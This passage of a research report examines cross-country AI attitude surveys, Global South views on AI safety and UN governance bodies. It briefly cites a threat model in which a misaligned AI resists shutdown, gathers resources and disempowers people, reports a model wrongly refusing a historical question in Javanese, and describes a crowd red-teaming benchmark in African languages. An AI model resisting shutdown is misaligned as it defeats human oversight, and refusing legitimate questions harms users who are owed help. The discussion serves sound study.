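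Four years later, 76% of Kenyans and South Africans in an online survey said they trusted AI. Perhaps Africans warmed to AI after ChatGPT appeared, or perhaps people with internet access had always liked it. The mention of robots may also have frightened people in 2021. Repeating the 2021 question would help to decide between these explanations. The latest edition, with 143,459 interviews in 140 countries according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *About the Poll*, was an opportunity to do so, but the question lists for 2023 and 2025 do not include it.

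### Danger or a bet

The word "risk" also causes difficulties. Before the first World Risk Poll, Gallup held 90 long test interviews in eight countries, including ten in Hindi, ten in Bengali, ten in Indonesia and ten in Nigeria. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Talking Risk* (2019) reports that most people associated risk with danger or loss. A sizeable proportion thought of money instead, and they tended to see a risk as a bet that might ruin them or make them rich. In some languages, the word for risk had more than one meaning.

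Gallup wrote a definition of "risk" for interviewers to read out, which covers danger, harm and loss but also the possibility of reward. In the 2019 questionnaire, Gallup also asked people whether the word made them think more of opportunity or of danger. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Understanding the Poll* concludes that people can view risk positively or negatively, "depending on culture and language".

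If a pollster asks about "the risks of AI" without a definition, some respondents could think of a machine going wrong and others of an investment, which would make their answers hard to compare. The World Risk Poll avoids this problem by asking about help and harm.

"Safety" caused fewer problems in the tests, and Gallup decided that it needed no definition. But much of what people described was security, such as police, walls and locks, though they also mentioned seatbelts and being at home. This hardly matters in a survey about everyday dangers, but in a survey about AI safety, people would again confuse protection from accidents with protection from intruders. The confusion does not come only from translation, since Britain was one of the eight countries.

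### Three levels of measurement invariance

Careful translation makes it more likely that two versions of a question mean the same thing, but it cannot show that they do. Statisticians can check this by testing for measurement invariance, if researchers ask several questions about one attitude. They usually assume that each answer works like this:

answer = starting point + weight × attitude + chance

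The weight is how strongly answers to a question depend on the person's attitude. The starting point reflects how easy the question is to agree with, whatever the person's attitude. Translating "good" as "wonderful" makes a statement harder to agree with, which lowers its starting point.

There are three usual levels of invariance, and thermometers illustrate them well:

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | Comparison with thermometers | What researchers can then compare |
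|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | which questions belong together | Celsius and Fahrenheit: both measure temperature | the general shape of the attitude |
| Metric | the weights as well | Celsius and Kelvin: a rise of one degree is the same | how the attitude is related to age, education and so on |
| Scalar | the starting points as well | two Celsius thermometers | average scores |

To test each level, statisticians force the weights, and then the starting points, to be equal across countries. If the model then fits the answers much worse, the questions do not work the same way in every country.

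Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) compared answers to a short scale of attitudes to AI from 511 Poles, who used a Polish translation, with those from 230 Britons and 300 Americans, who used the English original. Respondents rated four statements from 1 to 10: that AI would improve their life, that it would improve their work, that they would use it in future, and that it was positive for humanity.

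The scale passed the configural test, but it passed the metric test only after the researchers let the weight of the statement about humanity vary between countries. It failed the scalar test, where a standard measure of fit fell by 0.025, more than the 0.010 they had allowed. They advise against comparing average attitudes between the three countries. For instance, Americans averaged 6.17 on the statement about humanity and Poles 5.66, and this difference could come from either opinion or the questionnaire.

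The Polish translation may have changed the meaning of the item. Where the English item has AI technology "is positive for humanity", the Polish has *jest pozytywna dla ludzkości/przynosi ludzkości korzyści* ("is positive for humanity/brings humanity benefits"). Someone who thinks that AI brings some benefits but does more harm could agree that it "brings humanity benefits" and reject the claim that it "is positive for humanity". This would be a simpler explanation than the one Talik and colleagues suggest, which is that cultures differ in what they consider good for humanity.

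Language is not the only possible explanation, though. The Britons and Americans read the same English, and a test of three countries together does not show which of them differ. Recruitment also differed. A polling institute surveyed the Poles online, while the Britons and Americans came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, and were about seven or eight years younger on average.

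Other tests have had similar results. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, a 2026 study of AI agents in online dating, compared an English questionnaire with a version in another language and found that five of the seven questions worked the same way in both. The two that did not were about being on the receiving end of someone else's agent, while every question about sending one's own agent passed. People may judge their own convenience much the same way everywhere but have different ideas about what is polite or strange. Those two questions hardly changed the study's main results, so a failed test does not always make a comparison useless.

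*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested a scale of support for military AI in nine countries. Each question was equally strongly related to the underlying attitude in every country. But when the researchers treated support as a single attitude, people with the same level of support answered some questions differently depending on their country. The researchers advise some caution in comparing countries' averages.

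The statement that failed in the Polish study closely resembles a question in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Their main finding was that, in every country, optimism about science and technology in general was among the leading predictors of a favourable view of AI. This finding depends less on the question working the same way in every language than a ranking of countries would, because a translation that raised everyone's answers slightly would leave the pattern in place.

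Some tests of whether survey answers are comparable across languages check how answers to related questions in the same interview fit together. These tests cannot be used on a single question, such as Pew's about excitement and concern. Research comparing countries is also scarce. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that only 10.4% compared several countries, while 28.3% covered the United States and 5.6% India. Artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI that most worries people concerned about extinction, was almost absent from the surveys and experiments reviewed.

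### City dwellers and everyone else

Even a perfectly translated question gives misleading results if the people surveyed don't represent the population being described. The research firm Forrester surveyed about 1,500 people in "metro India", the country's biggest cities, and found that 95% knew about AI, according to Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety*. In Pew's face-to-face interviews across the country, only 46% of Indians had heard or read at least a little about it. The Outlook Business headline nevertheless describes "Indians" as the most aware and the most fearful of the three nationalities surveyed.

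The Australian figures show that sampling is not the whole explanation. Forrester found that 65% of Australians knew about AI, while Pew found that 97% had heard of it. The two surveys therefore rank India and Australia in opposite order on awareness. Forrester's question was probably harder to say yes to, since someone can have heard of AI without claiming to know about it. If it was also harder for Indians, leaving out small towns and villages raised the Indian figure by more than the 49-point gap suggests. City dwellers in India may also be more willing than Australians to say they know about something.

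Online panels in poorer countries also lean towards educated city dwellers. Ipsos (2025) used such panels for a 2024 survey that Google commissioned in India, Nigeria and other countries. Pollsters can give more weight to a panel's older or less educated members, but this still leaves out anyone who is not on the panel.

Samples that overrepresent educated city dwellers who are often online probably make poorer countries look more enthusiastic about AI than they are. Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education were generally more concerned than excited, and that people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited. But such samples may overstate particular worries. In the Forrester survey, people who knew more about AI were more likely to believe it is biased, so a sample of well-informed city dwellers would exaggerate how common that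 belief is.

### Counting people without a view

If 20 of 100 people polled in one country are concerned about AI, 40 are not, and 40 have no view, pollsters can report that 20% of everyone is concerned. They can also leave out the people without a view and report that 20 of the remaining 60, or 33%, are concerned. If everyone in a neighbouring country has a view and 30% are concerned, the first country is less worried than its neighbour by the first calculation and more worried by the second. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures how common concern is among everyone polled, and the second measures how common it is among people who have a view.

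The next table does the same with real figures from Pew Research Center. The last column assumes that everyone who gave no answer was concerned, which is very unlikely but sets an upper limit.

| Country | Mainly concerned, % of everyone | No answer, % | Mainly concerned, % of those who answered | Upper limit, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19 | 26 | 26 | 45 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 20 | 30 | 44 |
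| South Africa | 30 | 10 | 33 | 40 |
| Kenya | 31 | 10 | 34 | 41 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 5 | 34 | 37 |
| Brazil | 48 | 5 | 51 | 53 |
| United States | 50 | 1 | 51 | 51 |

Leaving out people who gave no answer shrinks the gap between India and Indonesia from 13 points to 8 and eliminates the gap between Brazil and the United States.

People can have reasons other than ignorance for not answering. In Gallup's tests for the World Risk Poll, some religious respondents were reluctant to predict the future, and some people hesitated to say whether their finances would improve because it might tempt fate. A question about what AI will do in the next 20 years could prompt the same reluctance. The available answers also affect the results. When interviewers in 2021 invited people to say they had no opinion, about a third of people worldwide chose neither "mostly help" nor "mostly harm".

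### Which comparisons to trust

Trends within one country are the safest comparisons, as long as pollsters keep the same wording, translation and method. If a Hindi word for "concerned" is too strong, it is too strong every year, so it has little effect on the change from one year to the next. The 14-point fall in Indonesians' trust that AI companies would protect their data is a comparison of this kind, though it describes only Indonesians who answer online surveys. India's AI Monitor results for 2025 and 2026 can't be compared in this way, because Ipsos changed its method in between. Small changes in wording can also make a trend unreliable. In 2019, interviewers for the World Risk Poll described AI as machines or robots that can "think and make decisions", and in 2021 they added "on their own". In 2019 they had also asked about AI as part of a list with genetically modified food and nuclear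 power, which may have made people think of other controversial technologies.

Large gaps between countries in a single survey are also fairly safe to treat as real. Even if every Indian who gave Pew no answer had been concerned, the Indian total would have been 45%, still below the American 50%. A badly chosen word could explain part of the 31-point gap, but it would have to distort the question severely to explain all of it.

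The figures for Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa are within two points of each other, which is too close to rank the three countries. With samples of 1,000 people, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 3 or 4 points between two countries with identical opinions, even without any effects of translation or missing answers.

Combining rankings from different surveys is even less reliable. In the World Risk Poll, 36% of men and 30% of women in Southeast Asia expected AI mostly to help, compared with 42% and 35% worldwide, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, 2024). But in the AI Monitor, Indonesia, the region's largest country, is among the countries most excited about AI in the world. An editor could present Southeast Asia as either cautious or enthusiastic by choosing which survey to quote, without misquoting either.

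## How researchers and civil society in the Global South receive the existential risk argument

Pollsters have rarely asked people in the Global South about extinction, but researchers and campaigners there have written about it. Some object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Others reply that a catastrophe would also reach countries with no say over the most advanced AI, so those countries have a strong claim to be heard. Still others say little about extinction and want "AI safety" to cover local languages, dependence on foreign companies and weak institutions.

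These views have overlapping supporters. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, a group that trains AI safety researchers in Africa, has co-written papers supporting both of the last two. Most of the debate is in English and aimed at an international audience, so it shows what specialists think but provides little evidence of what the general public thinks.

### Harms that have already happened

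In *A new writing series*, which introduced a Brookings series on how regions such as Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia see AI safety, Okolo (2025) argues that discussions of the subject have focused disproportionately on speculative existential risks and played down present harms to society. Orembo (2026), who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, makes a related objection in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. In July 2026 the UN secretary-general told a meeting in Geneva that safety travels with the technology once countries agree on how to test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo argues that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is.

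*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives many examples of present harms. Activists in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, fear that the authorities will use new facial recognition cameras to watch them. Ugandan police say such cameras have helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, which worries activists who don't trust the police with the technology. Face-analysis software can also be biased. In one well-known test, it misclassified 34.7% of dark-skinned women and 0.8% of light-skinned men.

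*AI and the falling sky*, a paper with a co-author at the University of Ghana, warns of conflicts of interest when prominent technologists lead public debates on ethics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy people in the North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It says existential risks should not be played down entirely, and objects mainly to ranking them first.

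An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that whether a threat is existential depends on how vulnerable a society is as well as on the threat. A failed harvest that causes a bad year in a rich country may cause famine in a poor one. On this view, AI could pose an existential risk to parts of the South even without superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord would probably not call the ruin of a single country existential, but someone who rejects the label can still accept that the country is in danger.

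*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports finding no attempts to address racism against Black people in the AI safety literature it examined. This is some evidence of neglect, but it does not show that worry about extinction caused the neglect. Researchers may never have been interested in the subject. The distraction argument is a causal claim, and part of it can be tested.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

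Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They used the website Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants rated statements about what AI might do after the reading stage. If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should be less concerned about those harms.

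The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, and with so many, a few will appear correct by chance. "Unclear" marks results that did not hold up after the researchers corrected for this.

| What people rated | First measured | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
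| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harms, if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In June, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reached a compatible conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They find that concern rises when messages are about things like jobs and mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action.

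This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which fear of extinction stops readers caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence about governments, funders and summit organisers, the groups many critics have in mind, because money spent on one risk can't also be spent on another. A study using a few headlines also can't measure the effect of years of coverage. Hoes is more cautious in a University of Zurich press release than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

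The experiment also doesn't include anyone from the countries whose harms the critics say are being ignored. Kenyans who heard doctored audio clips during the 2022 election may have firmer views on misinformation than Americans do, so reading headlines may barely change their minds. But people who have heard little about AI may be easier to sway. A search found no repeat of the experiment in the Global South, although online panels in Kenya or Indonesia would make one fairly easy.

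### What African governments talk about instead

If existential risk had displaced other concerns among African governments, it should be prominent in what they publish. Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, as well as the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union.

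The thirteen countries' strategies all put heavy emphasis on development, and six scored low on safety. Where governments discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They paid little attention to the concentration of power or the dangers of more capable AI, although Morocco went further than the rest. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber" worried him more than AI.

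These documents focus on economic growth, leaving little room for extinction risk and often little for present harms. The distraction argument may be right about summits and foundations in rich countries, but it does not describe African governments well. The scores depend on the judgement of two writers who want governments to take long-term risks more seriously and had to leave out some texts because of language. Speeches are also a poor guide to what ministries do.

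One explanation is that AI safety is a luxury for a government short of hospitals. The philanthropist Tony Elumelu has said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people there lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation is only partly right, because disinformation and job losses are already occurring and dependence on foreign technology is growing. If a government waits until it is richer, others may make the important decisions first.

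### Bystanders with a claim to be heard

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for caring about catastrophe. They describe six dangers from AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. Five are poverty, more damaging wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation and the subordination of local cultures. The sixth is mass death, possibly including extinction, which they think misalignment could cause. A system whose goals only roughly match what people want might avoid being switched off, gather resources and eventually disempower anyone who could interfere.

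One paper argues that mass death from AI would be terrible anywhere but "particularly unjust" in countries that did not build the technology and gained least from it. These countries also can't protect themselves by acting only at home. People could get round a government's block on an AI service, and the data centres may be abroad. Even an effective ban would not help if a system running in another country caused a global catastrophe. The paper therefore urges governments to form coalitions and put pressure on AI companies while the technology is still in development.

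Abungu and colleagues also argue that extinction would violate the care for future generations found in the traditions of many communities in the South. This reason to care about extinction doesn't depend on the philosophy behind Bostrom's definition, since someone can value future generations without being a utilitarian or wanting people to become posthuman. The evidence is thin, though, because they cite only one example, a 1955 work on southern Africa.

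Their paper also takes a less favorable view of the optimism that pollsters find. It treats high trust in AI as a weakness, because AI systems can more easily manipulate people who trust them.

A reader who thinks extinction is very unlikely can accept all of this and still rank extinction last on the list. The claim to be heard would still stand, because it also rests on the other five dangers, but a good claim doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen.

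Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, argue that some countries in the South have more influence than people assume. Training advanced AI takes enormous computing power, and some of it could be in countries like India, which had already built 18 supercomputers. People in these countries could also adapt openly released models in dangerous ways, so their governments' rules matter. Developers also hire workers there to rate AI answers for a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People who put present harms first often describe such work as exploitation. Abungu, Malonza and Adan treat it as a source of influence, because a government that regulates the work can affect how companies train their models. That influence may not last, since AI can now do some of the rating.

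The final source of influence is diplomacy. Developing countries have changed international rules on patents by insisting that public health comes first, and rules on climate by arguing that cutting carbon would hold back their growth. Abungu, Malonza and Adan ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Judging by Iluobe and Selvan's findings, many African governments have since come close to that view. That would make them unlikely allies for anyone who wants to slow AI down.

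The argument works better for India and Brazil, which have computing power or diplomatic weight, than for Malawi, which has little of either. Singapore, another of the paper's main examples, is a rich country that the 2024 paper excludes from the Global South.

Few people in Africa work full time on AI safety. The founder of AI Safety Nigeria tries to bring catastrophic risk into discussions at the UN's telecommunications agency, and writes in *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands".

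### A wider meaning of safety

That count depends on the definition of AI safety. Segun and colleagues, who include Abungu, are a group of 25 on their own, and not all of them work on catastrophes. They define AI safety to cover significant threats from AI to the security of people and the environment, ranging from faked election recordings to toxic electronic waste.

Dependence on foreign companies is one of the main concerns of researchers and civil society in the Global South. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a $1 billion programme in Kenya. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so its researchers struggle to run the large automated tests that AI safety institutes elsewhere use. Weak institutions are another concern. In an international index, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any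 activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, even counting work outside government.

Writers on other regions have similar concerns. Cai and Guan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that the concentration of money and models deepens dependence on a handful of countries and large firms. Segun and colleagues point out that China is one of those countries. Okolo reports that Maia Levy-Daniel wants technical safety measures and rules suited to Latin America, and that Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon want tests in several Southeast Asian languages. A literature review by Frimpong (2024), *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, lists existential risk among Western worries, and dependence, state control and jobs among African and Asian ones. But Frimpong could only read sources in English, a serious weakness in a study of this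 subject.

This wider meaning of safety goes beyond even the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, which mostly leaves out questions of power. Calling dependence on a foreign company a safety problem makes the term less precise, because a country can depend on one for decades without the company's AI hurting anyone. But if a hospital rents its diagnostic system from abroad and the system starts making mistakes, the health ministry may not be able to inspect it or find a replacement, even though the company can correct it. Specialists would not call this loss of control, because someone can still stop the system, though the patients have little reason to care about the distinction.

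Local conditions also matter to people who worry mainly about catastrophe. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that safety tests designed in the West can miss ways AI could cause severe harm in Africa. A well-equipped power company could repair the damage from a cyberattack in a day, but the same attack on a less well-equipped company might leave a hospital without electricity for weeks.

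### From 42,000 submissions to 4,216 tests

The most practical attempt to change what AI safety covers is GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. In March 2026 GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, and Zindi, a data science platform, invited people across Africa to make AI language models misbehave in African languages. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, the results came out on 29 July.

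The 320 participants sent in more than 42,000 attempts. The organisers checked that each was complete and removed near-duplicates, so that nobody could inflate the results by rewording the same attempt. Several AI models then scored each attempt on a 20-point scale, partly for whether the tested model had really failed and whether the attempt reflected local culture. The failure also had to recur under controlled conditions. About one attempt in ten passed, leaving 4,216 tests from 307 people.

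A third of the tests are in Swahili and more than a fifth are in Hausa. Most of the rest are in Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan. The largest categories of harm are harmful instructions (14.5%) and illegal activity (13.0%), followed by misinformation and cybersecurity (9.3% each), unsafe medical advice (7.7%), bias (7.0%), violence (6.3%) and hate or harassment (6.1%).

A developer in San Francisco would recognise all of these categories. What is new about the benchmark is its languages, including prompts that mix several, and its local content, such as false medical advice that only people in one region would find believable. It therefore extends the usual idea of chatbot safety to more people but changes the idea itself much less. Problems such as dependence on Huawei or a weak data protection office would be hard to test with a prompt.

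The percentages reflect what people submitted and what the judges accepted. They do not show that models are least safe in Swahili, since Zindi may have attracted many Swahili speakers. GSMA also gives no comparable results for English, so the benchmark's headline figures do not measure the gap between languages.

The use of AI judges is a possible weakness. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that such judges are probably less reliable in languages with little digital text. An AI judge that handles Akan poorly might miss an insult that any speaker in Kumasi would recognise, and the benchmark would then lose the kind of test it was meant to collect. Having fluent speakers check a sample in each language would show how often this happens.

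### Less safe and less helpful in Javanese

In a 2024 test in 19 languages, OpenAI's GPT-4 model produced harmful content 1% of the time in English, 34% in Javanese, 32% in Hausa and 38% in Igbo, according to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026). Javanese has 83 million speakers, most of them in Indonesia, but little of the digital text that developers use for training.

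The model was also less helpful in languages with little data, where it followed instructions only about 80% of the time, compared with almost perfectly in English. Lucas and colleagues give the example of a student who asks about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66 and gets a thoughtful answer in English but a refusal in Javanese. Yet the model would write ethnic slurs in Javanese that it refused to write in English.

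These figures are old, and the gap may have narrowed since. In their introduction, Lucas and colleagues attribute the example to GPT-5, a later model, but the study they cite tested GPT-4. Peppin and colleagues report results from the same study, so their paper is not independent confirmation.

The explanation for the gap is more likely to still hold than the exact numbers. Developers do much of a model's safety training after its main training, by rewarding it for good answers. A second AI system, called a reward model, often scores the answers. According to Lucas and colleagues, reward models are right only 49–50% of the time in languages with little data. That is no better than chance, so their scores can't teach a model what to refuse in those languages. Researchers have also paid the problem little attention. Only 18 of the 207 studies that Lucas and colleagues reviewed tested such languages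 in any depth.

A model that does what its makers intend in English but not in Javanese is only partly aligned. Work on local languages and work on existential risk are therefore more closely related than the argument that existential risk is a distraction suggests. Developers use the same kind of training to keep slurs out of chatbots and to give more powerful systems acceptable goals. A failure in Javanese shows that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, though it does not prove that the training will fail to give more powerful systems acceptable goals.

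Lucas and colleagues want developers to report harmful answers and wrongful refusals together for each language, because a model that refused every request would give no harmful answers but would be useless. They also want the people affected to help decide what counts as harm. These proposals matter because at least 22 countries require automated content moderation, and a government could use an overcautious filter to keep people from discussing events like Indonesia's 1965–66 killings.

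### Which loss of control?

Under the heading "militarization, abuse and loss of control", Segun and colleagues discuss drones that accidentally hit civilians, armed groups that might seize military AI, and mercenaries who use it without oversight. These are serious dangers in the Sahel, but they mostly arise because the wrong people control the technology or nobody holds its users to account. Segun and colleagues do not discuss a system that escapes everyone's control in that section. The categories that GSMA names, which cover 73% of the benchmark, do not include that risk either.

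Part of the reason is probably practical. Anyone with a phone can test what a chatbot writes in Hausa, but few African researchers have the computing power and access to test whether an advanced system would resist being switched off.

The results on language suggest an easier first test. If a model follows instructions less reliably in Javanese, it may also be less likely to stop when told to in that language. Testers could give an AI agent a routine task, such as sorting a clinic's records, tell it to stop halfway through, and compare how often it stops in English, Javanese and Swahili. We found no published test of this kind.

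## What this means for legitimate international AI governance

Legitimacy is the rightfulness of an institution's authority. Footballers accept a penalty they disagree with if both teams agreed to the rules, the referee applies them evenly, and matches go better with a referee than without one. People can similarly judge an international institution by who has a say, how it decides and what it achieves, which political scientists call input, throughput and output legitimacy.

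An institution can pass one test and fail another. A small group of engineers might write excellent rules that nobody else had a say in, for example, or a meeting of every government might be fair but achieve nothing. Language matters for all three tests. If an institution publishes only in English, an Indonesian fisherman who can't read English can't respond to a call for comments or check the reasoning behind a decision, and he may never hear of a warning that concerns him.

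### Three bodies that advise governments

In August 2025 the UN created two bodies on AI, as set out in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but does not recommend policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss that report and many other topics. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, is a separate evidence review. None of the three can make binding rules.

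| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts: 15 from Western Europe and allied countries, 10 from Asia and the Pacific, 8 from Africa, 4 from Latin America and the Caribbean, 3 from Eastern Europe | all UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | expert writers, and advisers whom about 30 governments and several international bodies nominated |
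| Working languages | none in the founding resolution | none in the founding resolution | English |
| Translations | one search turned up only English | unclear | unclear; an earlier edition had summaries in Arabic and Chinese |
| Ways in for outsiders | working groups, informal consultation of experts | written submissions | comments from nominees and invited reviewers |

### Who has a say

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the Panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN secretary-general picked the nominees, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026. The UN's Western group, which for this purpose includes the United States, Israel and Turkey, has about an eighth of the world's population and more than a third of the seats. Asia and the Pacific has more than half of the population and a quarter of the seats. India has one member,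 and Indonesia, Kenya and Tanzania have none.

Nationality is only a rough guide to whose experience the members bring. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. Other members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. But some members know the language problem well. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, and Leslie Teo leads work on a language model for Southeast Asia.

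A scientific panel doesn't have to mirror the world's population, because its members serve as individuals rather than as representatives. But experts tend to ask about problems they have seen and cite studies they can read. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) itself warns that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from rich, English-language settings.

The safety report does better than the Panel in that Indonesia and Kenya both nominated advisers to it. But the two are less independent of each other than they look. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and the Panel cites the safety report repeatedly. If the two agree, a government shouldn't count them as two separate opinions.

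The Dialogue is open to every member state. Before its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, civil society and individuals in every UN region, according to a United Nations announcement (2026). The announcement doesn't break them down by country or language, so most could have come from a few countries.

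A ministry may also be invited but unable to afford the flight. The UN General Assembly left travel support for developing countries to voluntary donations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

The public has fewer ways to reach the Panel than to reach the Dialogue. The Panel's UN web page offers a mailing list. The co-chairs also answer to the General Assembly up to twice a year, but a nurse in Mombasa would have to persuade Kenya's diplomats to ask her question.

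### How they decide, and in which languages

The General Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian expert, who works for a state-owned bank, of a conflict of interest.

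Once in office, the members are fairly well protected from political pressure. They must disclose their interests, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. This was sensible, because a reader who knows only that the report reflects "a broad consensus" can't tell which findings the members argued over.

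The UN's official languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They do not include Hindi, Indonesian or Swahili, which together have around a billion speakers, and the resolution has no clause on translation. The search found only an English version of the Panel's report, but this is weak evidence because other versions may exist or be on the way. The files for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim predecessor of the safety report, include summaries in Arabic and Chinese.

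Translation into Hindi, Indonesian and Swahili happens only if someone chooses to do it. The UN's news service already publishes in Hindi and Swahili, so the UN would have some existing work to build on.

### What they achieve

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its preliminary report within five months of its appointment. A free assessment by 40 specialists is useful to a government with no AI laboratory of its own. The Panel states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

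It is too early to tell whether governments will act differently as a result. The Dialogue's main product is a summary by its co-chairs. At the next meeting, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs will consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities. The General Assembly may then decide whether either body should continue in its present form.

The resolution also excludes military AI from both bodies' remit, which is a large gap. Public opinion suggests that people want international rules most for military AI.

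### What people in seven countries prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people. Respondents first said how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals about AI at work, in policing and in war.

Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

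| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | safety, uncertain | governments | national |
| Britain | 5.54 | safety | governments | international |
| United States | 5.40 | safety | governments | no clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | safety | governments | international |
| Brazil | 5.28 | safety | firms, slightly | international |
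| South Africa | 5.07 | safety | no clear preference | international |
| India | 4.77 | safety, uncertain | no clear preference | international |

Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. In China and India, the preference for safety was small enough that it could be due to chance, though it was clear when the researchers left out the survey weights. The preference for international rules was modest for work and policing and stronger for war.

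Brazil, India and South Africa all favoured international rules, while the two countries that build the most advanced AI did not. Diplomats from the Global South can fairly cite this when they ask for a bigger role for the UN.

The figures for India need particular caution. The respondents came from online panels, and 58% of the Indians had higher education. To correct for this, the survey company counted some less-educated respondents as 17 people each. More than half of the Indians also failed an attention check, which told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" regardless of what news they followed. Leaving out everyone who failed it made little difference to the overall results.

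China's first place may partly reflect how people there use rating scales, since Chinese respondents gave higher marks to every kind of proposal. The choices between proposals are safer to compare because everyone had to pick one.

Translation probably distorted the answers less here than in many surveys. The English questionnaire uses the phrase "people's safety against AI harms", which makes it clear who needs protection even in a language with one word for safety and security. But it doesn't specify which harms, so one respondent may have thought of losing her job and another of a machine that nobody could stop.

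### From worry to rules

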